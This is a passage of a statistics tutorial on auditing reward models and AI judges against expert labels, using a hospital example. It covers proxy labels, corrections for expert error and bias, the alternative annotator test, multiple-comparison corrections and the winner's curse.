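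Suppose the AI judge puts A's accuracy at 82% on the 300 pairs the physicians labelled and at 80% on 5,000 others. The physicians' pairs were apparently a little easier than average, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ the estimate drops from 78% to $78 - 0.6 \times 2$, or 76.8%.

If $r$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $F$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

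When proxy labels are plentiful, the factor in brackets is close to $1 - r^2$. For $r = 0.6$ it is 0.64, so 192 expert labels combined with proxy labels give as much precision as 300 expert labels alone. In the hospital example, the standard error falls from 2.4 to 1.9 points if the pairs are independent.

A correlation of 0.6 takes a better proxy than it may seem to. When every verdict is a choice between two responses, $Y$ and $F$ are equal exactly when the expert and the proxy agree. The table shows what different levels of agreement are worth, for a reward model with 78% accuracy by either standard and unlimited proxy labels:

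| Proxy agrees with expert | Correlation $r$ | Variance factor | Expert labels equivalent to 300 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 278 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.83 | 248 |
| 85% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 205 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 149 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.27 | 81 |

An AI judge that agrees with physicians 75% of the time saves so few expert labels that it is hardly worth using. At 95% agreement it saves most of them, though a hospital with such a judge might consider using it instead of A.

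The simplest version of the method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone if the proxy is weak. When $Y$ and $F$ have the same variance and proxy labels are unlimited, this choice multiplies the variance by $2(1-r)$, which exceeds 1 when $r$ is below 0.5.

The method also works for estimating one model's lead over another, and it combines well with labelling only the pairs on which the two models disagree. The proxy labels every such pair in a large pool, and experts label a random subset. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs and the true lead is 5 points, an AI judge that agreed with physicians on 80% of those disagreements would reduce the number of physician labels needed from 123 to about 83. The judge may well agree with physicians less often on these pairs than on ordinary ones, so the hospital should measure its agreement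 on these pairs specifically.

### Certifying an error rate with an imperfect judge

Researchers have recently studied the errors that AI judges introduce. In a review of the field, Kaplan reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. Kaplan also credits Feng and colleagues (2026) with a method that accounts for an AI judge's mistakes when an evaluator wants to show that failures are rarer than a set limit.

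A long-established correction for imperfect medical tests shows what such an adjustment involves. Suppose the AI judge marks a share $q$ of A's verdicts as wrong. Expert labels show that it marks a share $t$ of A's real errors and a share $f$ of its correct verdicts. A's error rate $e$ then satisfies $q = te + f(1-e)$, so

$$e = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

If the judge flags 20% of all verdicts as wrong, and it flags 85% of real errors and 5% of correct verdicts, the corrected error rate is $(0.20 - 0.05)/(0.85 - 0.05) = 0.15/0.80$, or 18.75%.

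Uncertainty in $t$ and $f$ adds to the uncertainty in the result. With plentiful proxy labels and a random sample of expert labels, this correction multiplies the variance of an expert-only estimate by $(1-r^2)/r^2$. The factor is 1.78 at $r = 0.6$, so the hospital would do better to ignore the judge. The correction helps only when $r$ is above 0.71. Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen $\lambda$ is always at least as good on the same data. The older correction is useful when the expert labels are not a random sample, for example when someone collected equal numbers of A's errors and correct verdicts, but it then relies on the judge having the same $t$ and $f$ in the new population.

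Both methods become unreliable when there are very few expert labels. If an AI judge agrees with the physicians on all 20 pairs in a small audit, prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ estimates a correction of zero with zero standard error. With 5,000 proxy labels, the interval for A's accuracy would then extend only about one percentage point either side of the estimate. Yet 20 agreements out of 20 are compatible with a judge that disagrees with physicians on up to 13.9% of pairs, so A's accuracy could be many points from the estimate. The Wald interval fails in the same way, but the failure is easier to overlook here because the total number of labels is large.

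Choosing $\lambda$ from a small sample is also risky. With 30 expert labels and an observed correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the variance factor could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 0.4. Tuning $\lambda$ on those same 30 labels also makes the standard error look smaller than it is. An auditor can avoid this by fixing $\lambda$ from earlier data. Below about 50 expert labels, reporting the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval from the expert labels alone is safer, with the proxy result given separately. For certification, the exact binomial plans keep their guarantee at any sample size, which neither correction does.

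### Running a reward model more than once

A reward model that writes out a judgment before giving its verdict may change that verdict from run to run, which adds noise that doesn't come from the experts. The auditor can reduce this noise by running the model several times on each pair and scoring the pair by the share of runs that agree with the expert label.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, the difference between the models' expected scores has a variance of 1/9 across questions, and each model's score on a given question has a variance of 1/6 across runs. With one run per model, the total variance is $1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6$, and three quarters of it comes from the runs, so using ten runs per model cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. To get the same improvement with single runs, an auditor would need about 600 labels instead of 198.

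The first few runs provide most of the gain. By the same formula, four runs give a minimum detectable difference of about 8.8 points, and an unlimited number would give 6.6. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only more labels can reduce it. Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if 198 questions with ten answers each were 1,980 independent observations. The auditor should average the runs for each question first and treat the 198 averages as the data.

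If a reward model outputs a one-word verdict with no reasoning before it, the auditor may be able to read the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict. Scoring the pair by the probability of the correct verdict removes all randomness between runs and takes only one run.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the generated text is, unless the developers will also use the model at the lower temperature. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, but averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The accuracy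 can also change, rising from 67% to 75% if the chances are instead spread evenly between one third and 1. Wang observed a similar shift in the source of the noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from randomness between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

Wang's measurements also suggest how much averaging can help. On HumanEval, a typical paired comparison needs a lead of about 8 points for significance with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged. These figures come from language models solving programming problems, and a reward model whose verdict changes between runs on only a few close pairs would gain much less. The auditor can check this by running the reward model twice on a few hundred unlabelled pairs and counting how often the verdict changes.

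Averaging the runs estimates how often a single run is right, which differs from how often a majority vote over the runs is right. If the model chooses correctly in 60% of runs on a pair, the average score is 0.6, but a majority of many runs would almost always be correct. The audit should report the average if developers will use one run per response in training. If they will use a vote of five, the auditor should treat each vote of five as a single verdict and repeat the whole vote.

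Repeated runs also refine the choice of pairs for the experts. Suppose A prefers the first response in nine runs out of ten and B in two out of ten. The gap of 0.7 measures how much the pair can affect the comparison, and calculating it takes no expert labels. The auditor draws pairs with probability proportional to the size of the gap and asks experts which response is better. If $\bar g$ is the average size of the gap over the whole pool and $\pi$ is now the share of sampled pairs on which the expert prefers the response that A favours more strongly than B does, A's lead is

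$$\delta = \bar g\,(2\pi - 1)$$

If both models are deterministic, every gap is 0 or 1, $\bar g$ is the discordance rate, and the design is again a random sample of the pairs on which they disagree.

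## When experts disagree or make mistakes

Every interval so far describes how often a reward model agrees with the recorded labels. If the physicians sometimes chose the worse response, that rate is not the same as how often the reward model is right, and collecting more labels does not remove the difference. *TreeAgent* (2026), which tests an AI system that labels forestry data, interprets its score as agreement with one expert rather than correctness, because only one expert labelled each tree.

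### How expert mistakes change a measured error rate

Let $e$ now be the share of pairs on which an expert picks the worse response, and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's true error rate. Suppose for the moment that every pair has a better response, and that the expert and the model make their mistakes independently. The audit records an error when the model is wrong and the expert right, or when the model is right and the expert wrong. When both are wrong they agree, and the audit counts a success. The measured error rate is therefore

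$$\varepsilon(1-e) + (1-\varepsilon)e = \varepsilon(1-2e) + e$$

If experts err on 10% of pairs, a reward model with a true error rate of 5% has a measured error rate of 14%, and a perfect one has a measured rate of 10%. No sample size can certify either of them below 10%, because more labels only narrow the interval around the measured rate, which includes the experts' errors. The plan that certifies a limit of 10% after 29 pairs without an error would pass a perfect reward model less than 5% of the time.

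If $e$ is known, the auditor can solve for the true error rate. With a measured error rate of $m$,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

For the hospital's two reward models, the correction gives:

| Expert error rate | A's true error rate | B's true error rate | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 6.0 points |
| 5% | 18.9% | 25.6% | 6.7 points |
| 10% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 7.5 points |
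| 15% | 10.0% | 18.6% | 8.6 points |

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by $1 - 2e$ also enlarges the standard error. At $e = 10\%$, a true limit of 10% corresponds to a measured limit of 18%, so the auditor has to show that a model measured at 14% is below that limit. An 80% chance of success takes about 534 labels, compared with 183 if the experts never erred.

Assuming a higher $e$ makes a reward model look better whenever its measured error rate is below 50%. This gives a developer who wants to pass an audit a reason to claim that the experts were careless, so the value of $e$ should come from data.

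### What mistakes do to a comparison

Expert mistakes do not affect the discordance rate $\psi$, which does not depend on the labels, but they do affect which model gets the credit. If experts would side with A on a share $\pi$ of disagreements when they make no mistakes, they actually side with A on $\pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)e$, and the measured lead becomes

$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,\delta$$

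The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $\psi/\delta^2$, so it grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. For a true lead of 5 points, a discordance rate of 20% and 80% power, the requirements for independent pairs are:

| Expert error rate | Measured lead | Labels on random pairs | Labels on disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 626 | 123 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 773 | 153 |
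| 10% | 4.0 points | 979 | 194 |
| 15% | 3.5 points | 1,280 | 254 |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 1,742 | 346 |

Only mistakes on the discordant pairs matter here. If physicians err on 10% of all pairs but on 25% of the discordant ones, which are harder, the hospital would need about 500 labels on discordant pairs instead of the 194 in the table.

Random mistakes by experts pull every measured difference towards zero. This makes an audit less likely to find a real difference when testing for superiority. It is more dangerous when testing for non-inferiority, because a worse model can pass. If B is 4 points worse than A and experts err on 20% of pairs, the measured deficit is only 2.4 points, so a large enough audit would wrongly accept B at a margin of 3 points. To correct for this, the auditor has to multiply the margin by the same factor of 0.6, which reduces it to 1.8 points. If B is as accurate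 as A, showing that it meets the smaller margin takes about 4,850 random pairs instead of 1,745.

### A second opinion or another pair

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask three experts and take the majority. If each errs independently on 20% of pairs, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4\%$$

The majority vote nearly halves the error rate, but it triples the cost. For the same 5-point lead, using only disagreements, the totals are:

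| Expert error rate | Error rate of a majority of three | Labels needed, one per pair | Labels needed, three per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 194 | 417 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 346 | 594 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 783 | 1,161 |

Labelling another pair is better than relabelling the same one at every error rate. Spreading three labels over three pairs cuts the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. Using all three on one pair multiplies the expected lead by $1 + 2e(1-e)$, which never exceeds 1.5. In *Don’t Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, for large enough budgets, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers, and they name reward modelling as a case of binary classification. They have no proof for smaller budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

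They also mention a scheme in which a third expert votes only if the first two disagree. At $e = 20\%$ this takes an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3, but each label still provides only about three quarters as much information as a label on a new pair.

In the hospital's audit, a second opinion takes 12 minutes, as long as a new case, because the second physician also has to read the case. Second opinions become more worthwhile when pairs are scarce or expensive, for instance because few patients have the disease or a lawyer has to write each question. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for costly items.

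Evidence from real experts supports the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators rate the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents, with three translators rating each output. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and checked how often a repeat study kept every significantly different pair of systems in the same order. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating each item once and covering twice as many documents, rather than rating each item twice. They caution that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

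Some research seems to recommend the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Forest vs Tree*. They extended a simulator by Wein and colleagues (2023), which generates responses from a pool of raters and two models, and fitted it to five sets of real ratings. The best number of raters per item depended mostly on the metric. Accuracy, measured against the most common response, was usually most reliable with one rater per item or very few, while metrics that compare the whole spread of responses often did best with dozens or hundreds.

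Pandita and colleagues ran simulations with ratings modelled on a set of toxic comments and a budget of 2,500 responses. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one response per item, 70% with five responses on each of 500 items, and 41% with 100 responses on each of 25 items. The simulated models also gave several responses per item, unlike most reward models, and the researchers have not tested their advice on newly collected data. For pairwise accuracy, though, their result agrees with Dorner and Hardt's.

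### Measuring how often experts are wrong

Correcting an absolute error rate requires an estimate of $e$, and for that some repeats are unavoidable. Two experts who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement on 82% of pairs implies an error rate of 10%, and agreement on 68% implies 20%.

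Published agreement rates suggest such error rates are realistic. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected ten sets of human labels. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with language models, two experts gave the same verdict 66% of the time. The formula is not exact for three possible verdicts, but this rate suggests that each expert departs from the shared view on roughly a fifth of comparisons. On a task with five categories, experts who rated the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers agreed 69% of the time.

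In medicine and law, the available figures measure agreement on scores rather than on pairs. When skilled annotators scored melanoma-related features of skin lesions, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.77. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) had three legal experts grade 50 answers to law-exam questions from 0 to 10. The average correlation was 0.70, and two experts' grades differed by an average of 1.95 points. Graders who differ by that much could easily rank two answers of similar quality in opposite orders.

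These rates also limit how high measured accuracy can go. If experts err on 10% of pairs, a perfect reward model agrees with a single expert 90% of the time, and a second expert agrees with the first 82% of the time. A's 78% is then not far below what a second physician would score.

The estimate of $e$ is imprecise in a small audit. Suppose the hospital asks a second physician to label 100 randomly chosen pairs from the audit, and the two physicians agree on 82. The Wilson interval for the agreement rate runs from 73% to 88%, which puts $e$ between about 6% and 16%. A's true error rate could then be anywhere from 9% to 18%, before allowing for uncertainty in the measured 22%. An auditor certifying a limit should use the lowest value of $e$ in its range, since that gives the highest corrected error rate.

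### Mistakes that favour one model

The correction depends heavily on assuming independence. Suppose the physicians learned from an outdated guideline that misleads them on 10% of pairs, and A was trained on the preferences of people who learned from the same guideline. On those pairs A and the physicians are wrong together, and every one is counted as a success in the audit. A's true error rate is then $22 + 10$, or 32%, while the corrected estimate would be 15%. Without the assumption, a measured rate of 22% and an $e$ of 10% imply only that the true rate lies between 12% and 32%.

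Repeat verdicts do not reveal a shared misconception, because physicians who share it also agree with each other. To find one, the hospital would have to check a sample of verdicts against a source outside the group, such as current guidelines, patient outcomes or a specialist who trained elsewhere.

Shared mistakes can also reverse a comparison. In Dorner and Hardt's more general model, experts may err at one rate, $e_A$, on pairs where only A is right and at another, $e_B$, on pairs where only B is right. The measured lead is

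$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e_A)\,\psi\pi - (1-2e_B)\,\psi(1-\pi)$$

Suppose A alone is right on 12.5% of pairs and B alone on 7.5%, so A's true lead is 5 points. If physicians and B are both biased toward long answers, the labels might be wrong on 30% of the pairs that only A gets right ($e_A$) and 10% of the pairs that only B gets right ($e_B$). A's measured lead is then $0.4 \times 12.5 - 0.8 \times 7.5$, or −1 point. Auditing more pairs with a single label each would only make the hospital more confident that B is better, when A is.

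This is one of Dorner and Hardt's exceptions to the rule of one label per item. If physicians make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three brings the measured lead back to about zero, and a majority vote of five puts A ahead by 1 point. But if most physicians would make the same mistake on the same pair, the majority label will be wrong. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and have several experts judge and discuss a random sample of 50 to 100 disagreements, looking for mistakes that consistently help one model.

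### When there is no single right answer

Experts can disagree even when they all judge carefully. One physician may prefer the response that recommends surgery because it offers a better chance of a cure, while another prefers the one that recommends waiting because it spares an elderly patient the risk. Neither has made a mistake, so there is no true label to recover and no $e$ to correct for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise distinguishes recovering a hidden true label from matching the actual distribution of human answers.

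Agreement rates don't show whether experts disagree or make mistakes. Suppose all physicians agree on half of the pairs and split 70 to 30 on the other half. Two random physicians then agree 79% of the time, exactly as they would if every pair had a right answer and each physician erred on 11.9% of them. Collecting three labels per pair would not help, because both explanations predict that all three match on 68.5% of pairs. With five labels, all five would match on 58.5% of pairs under the first explanation and 53.0% under the second, but this difference would show only that some pairs are more divisive than others. Showing experts the reasons for the opposite verdict is more informative, because an expert who then withdraws their own verdict probably made a mistake.

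Where disagreement is legitimate, the auditor has to decide what accuracy should mean:

- Agreement with a randomly chosen expert needs only one label per pair and no correction. Its ceiling is below 100%. In the example, a model that always sides with the majority scores 85%.
- Agreement with the majority of the profession has a ceiling of 100%, but estimating it requires several labels per pair, at least on a subsample.
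- A reward model that gives probabilities can be compared with the share of experts who prefer each response. A model that gives 70% on the divided pairs would then be exactly right. This takes many labels per pair, which is where Pandita and colleagues found large numbers of raters useful.

Only the first definition is feasible for an expert audit with a few hundred labels. The report should give the experts' rate of agreement with each other alongside the model's accuracy, because an accuracy of 78% is close to that rate if physicians agree 79% of the time but well below it if they agree 95% of the time.

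### When one expert labels many pairs

Suppose three physicians each labelled 100 of the hospital's 300 pairs, and A matched their labels on 84, 78 and 72 pairs. Physicians differ in their tastes and in how often they err, so each physician's 100 pairs form a cluster.

If A's true agreement rate varies between physicians with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the intraclass correlation is 0.02, but the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.02$, or about 3. The standard error of A's accuracy therefore rises from 2.4 to 4.1 points. With 30 physicians labelling ten pairs each, the same number of labels would give a standard error of 2.6 points.

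Three experts are too few to measure this variation. Their rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance alone would produce about 4. Treating the three as a sample from the profession gives a standard error of $6/\sqrt{3}$, or 3.5 points, and the multiplier from the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom is 4.3. The interval for A's agreement with physicians in general is therefore 63% to 93%, while the ordinary interval of 73% to 82% describes agreement with these three. A hospital whose own three specialists will set the standard can use the narrower interval, but a developer who writes "agrees with physicians 78% of the time" needs the wider one.

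Unanimity among three experts is weak evidence that most of their profession would agree. If all three prefer the same response, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of the profession that would also prefer it is $0.05^{1/3}$, or 37%. Three colleagues from one department may also share habits that the rest of the profession lacks, which can't be detected from their labels alone.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found the same problem in simulations based on real ratings. Tracking individual raters across items, instead of drawing new ones for each item, gave higher p-values and required larger budgets.

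Pairwise labels are less affected than scores by how harshly each expert grades. Riley and colleagues found that some translators graded much more harshly than others, but a harsh physician marks down both responses in a pair. They recommend that one rater judge all outputs for the same input, which an audit does automatically when it scores both reward models against the same label. They also recommend equal workloads. If one fast physician labels 200 of the 300 pairs, that physician's preferences count for two thirds of the result. Auditors should assign pairs to experts at random and record who labelled each one, so that they can check for differences between experts later.

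### Testing whether an AI judge could replace an expert

If experts often disagree, it is unreasonable to require that an AI judge match them perfectly before it supplies proxy labels. Calderon and colleagues propose a different standard in their alternative annotator test, which is that the judge should represent the group at least as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

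1. Set one person aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge agrees with the remaining people and how well the excluded person does. Whichever is closer wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of wins is higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers.
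4. Repeat for each person, and adjust the p-values because there are several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the people.

An auditor can put a reward model through the same test.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and earlier, and at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. With simple prompts, none passed on the full MT-Bench data, the only set of pairwise comparisons between language models. They point out that a judge is unlikely to pass when the remaining people disagree, because it is then unclear who represents them better.

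The test needs few items mainly because its margin for experts is wide. Suppose the judge and the excluded expert are equally good, and one or the other is closer to the remaining experts on 30% of items. A single comparison then needs about 46 items for 80% power with a margin of 20 points, about 186 with a margin of 10, and about 2,060 with the 3-point margin that the hospital chose for its reward models.

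Fan and colleagues set the margin to zero when they applied the test to LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Their judge takes the lowest of three language models' scores. Three legal experts had graded 50 answers, and the test excluded each expert in turn. The judge was closer than the excluded expert to the average of the other two on 36, 34 and 37 answers, so it passed against all three.

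This is good evidence that the judge is at least as consistent with these experts as they are with one another. But it is based on 50 answers, and the 95% Wilson interval for 34 wins out of 50 is 54% to 79%. The three comparisons share the same answers and experts, so they are not independent. Fan and colleagues also tried several judges, so the results for the one they adopted may be inflated. The experts had only brief calibration instructions, while two legally trained authors had refined the judge's prompt in a pilot study.

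The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange when physicians have little time. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its version, AltRA-Test, needs at least three labels per item from any mix of people. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. It then compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By default, the judge passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of 10% or more.

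Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items are often enough, and advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on that measure. Across 20 datasets and 18 language models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Some of that increase may come from choosing the prompt after seeing the results.

With three labels on each of 100 items, testing the judge takes 300 expert labels. That is as many as the hospital's whole audit, and more than twice the 123 it would need to compare A and B directly on the pairs where they disagree, if the labels contained no mistakes. The test makes sense only if the hospital will use the judge for many audits. A judge that passes may still share A's biases, which would affect every pair, just as one expert's biases would if that expert labeled the entire audit.

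## Comparing many models, examining subgroups and stopping early

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test, but audits usually involve more than one. The hospital can score many reward models on the 300 pairs the physicians label, break the results down by specialty, or check the totals every Friday while labels are still arriving. Each additional test increases the chance of at least one false positive.

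### Ten models, 45 comparisons

Ten reward models form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally accurate and the hospital tests every pair at the 5% level, it should expect about two false findings (45 × 0.05). False findings tend to come in groups, because a model that was lucky on these labels looks better than several others at once. If every pair of models disagrees equally often, the chance of at least one false finding is about 63%, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 runs.

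The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It reduced the rate in that simulation to 4.2%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. With 45 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0011, and detecting a 5-point lead at a discordance rate of 20% takes about 1,340 random pairs instead of 626. Planning fewer comparisons reduces the number of pairs needed. For example, a hospital that already uses model A needs only the nine comparisons between A and its challengers.

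Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,i/m$, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the hospital compares A with five challengers:

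| Challenger | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four differences are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

Holm limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. At a 5% limit, about one in 20 findings might be false. This guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positively related ones. Holm suits the choice of a single model, where one false finding could put the wrong model into use. When a developer is narrowing 30 variants down to a few for a second audit, Benjamini–Hochberg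 is a better fit, because a false finding requires some extra labels but a good variant that fails the screen is eliminated.

Soumik tested 20 combinations of AI judge and prompting method against a baseline. Two of the p-values were below 0.0001, and the next three smallest were 0.0009, 0.0039 and 0.011. Three of these five results are significant under the Holm correction, which requires the fourth p-value to be below 0.0029, while all five are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

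The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor ran, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's correction to all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction, although each would pass an uncorrected test. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Paired tests might have found some of these gaps significant.

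### One test for all the models at once

An auditor can also begin with an overall test of whether the models differ at all. Mandujano Reyes recommends a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation that remains after removing each question's difficulty. It had a false-positive rate of 5.2% in the simulation with four equal models. For right-or-wrong scores, Mandujano Reyes suggests the Friedman test as a check. On such scores its statistic is

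$$Q = \frac{(K-1)\left(K\sum_j G_j^2 - T^2\right)}{KT - \sum_i L_i^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models, $G_j$ is the number of pairs that model $j$ gets right, $L_i$ is the number of models that get pair $i$ right, and $T$ is the total number of correct verdicts. The auditor compares $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Pairs that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, do not affect the result. With two models, $Q$ is the square of the $z$ in the approximate McNemar test.

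Mandujano Reyes also applied these tests to the 1,497-question comparison mentioned earlier, in which six small language models had accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1%. Both overall tests gave a p-value of about 0.0005, while an analysis that didn't account for the models answering the same questions gave 0.013. Five of the 15 pairwise comparisons were significant before correction, and three were still significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. Only two of those three were significant in a mixed-effects regression, where the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

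The correction is still needed after a significant overall test. If one of ten models is much worse than the other nine, and those nine are equal, the overall test will nearly always be significant, but any of the 36 comparisons among the equal models could still produce a false finding. Mandujano Reyes therefore corrects the pairwise tests as well. Holm's correction doesn't require an overall test first, so an auditor who only wants to know which models differ can skip the overall test.

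### Why the top scorer looks better than it is

Picking the highest score favours models that were lucky with the sample, so the winner's score overstates its true accuracy on average. For $K$ equally accurate models with discordance rate $\psi$ between any two of them, the expected overstatement is about

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Ten models with a true accuracy of 78% and a discordance rate of 20% would produce a winner that scores almost 81% on 300 labels, an overstatement of 2.8 points. With 100 labels, the overstatement would be 4.9 points.

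When the models' true accuracies differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a general formula for the overstatement, which depends on the share of the spread in scores that comes from noise. If the ten true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points, the overstatement on 300 labels would fall from 2.8 to 1.9 points. The paper also covers a developer who keeps a change only when the score goes up. A change that makes a model worse by one standard error will still raise the score 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured effect will exceed the true effect by an average of 1.5 standard errors.

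In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. They ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, rescored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The winner's average error was 2.38 points, which their correction reduced to 0.73. To calculate the correction, they repeatedly drew a sample smaller than the original, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all the tasks. They then scaled the average excess down to the full sample size and subtracted it from the original winner's score.

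On the two full benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the correction lowered the top score by 3.1 and 3.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, it lowered the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise.

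Estimating the winner's accuracy on fresh labels removes the selection bias without any modelling. The hospital could choose a model on 200 pairs and estimate its accuracy on the other 100. The winner's luck on the first 200 doesn't affect its score on the rest, so the ordinary intervals are valid again. If the winner gets 78 of the 100 right, the Wilson interval is 68.9% to 85.0%, which is wider than the interval from all 300 labels but not biased by the selection. The hospital can also sample the two subsets differently, using pairs on which the models disagree to choose the model and random pairs to estimate its accuracy. If it then rejects the winner because of its score on the 100 pairs and tries the runner-up on the same pairs, it is selecting again, which can bias the new estimate.

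Fresh labels are even more important for certification. A reward model with an error rate of exactly 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-pair plan for certifying a rate below 10%. If ten such models take the test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

### Thirty labels per specialty

Suppose the 300 pairs cover ten medical specialties, with 30 pairs each. At 80% accuracy, the interval for one specialty extends about 14 points on either side, and the Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points in every specialty would take about 2,460 labels in total.

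Differences between specialties are just as uncertain. If the true accuracy were 80% in all ten, the best and worst observed accuracies would still differ by about 22 points on average. A result of 90% in cardiology and 67% in oncology, picked out because they are the extremes, could be due to chance. The chance that all ten 95% intervals contain their true values is also only 60%. To raise it to 95%, each interval must be a 99.5% interval, which extends about 20 points either side of the observed accuracy.

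Comparing two reward models within a specialty is harder still. At a discordance rate of 20%, only about six of the 30 pairs are discordant, and all six would have to favour the same model for an exact McNemar test to be significant. To show that model A's lead depends on the specialty, auditors need to test the difference between its leads in two specialties. That difference has a standard error of 11.5 points, so it must be at least about 23 points to be significant. Auditors sometimes report only that A is significantly better in cardiology but not in oncology, which does not show that the two leads differ.

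The winner's curse is also worse in subgroups. On 318 tasks from LiveBench, a collection of language-model tests, Xu and colleagues lowered the top score by 0.1 points to correct for it and found a single model in the leading group. On the 50 instruction-following tasks, they lowered the top score by 3.9 points, and the leading group contained 19 of the 81 models, which they could not separate.

### Borrowing strength from the other specialties

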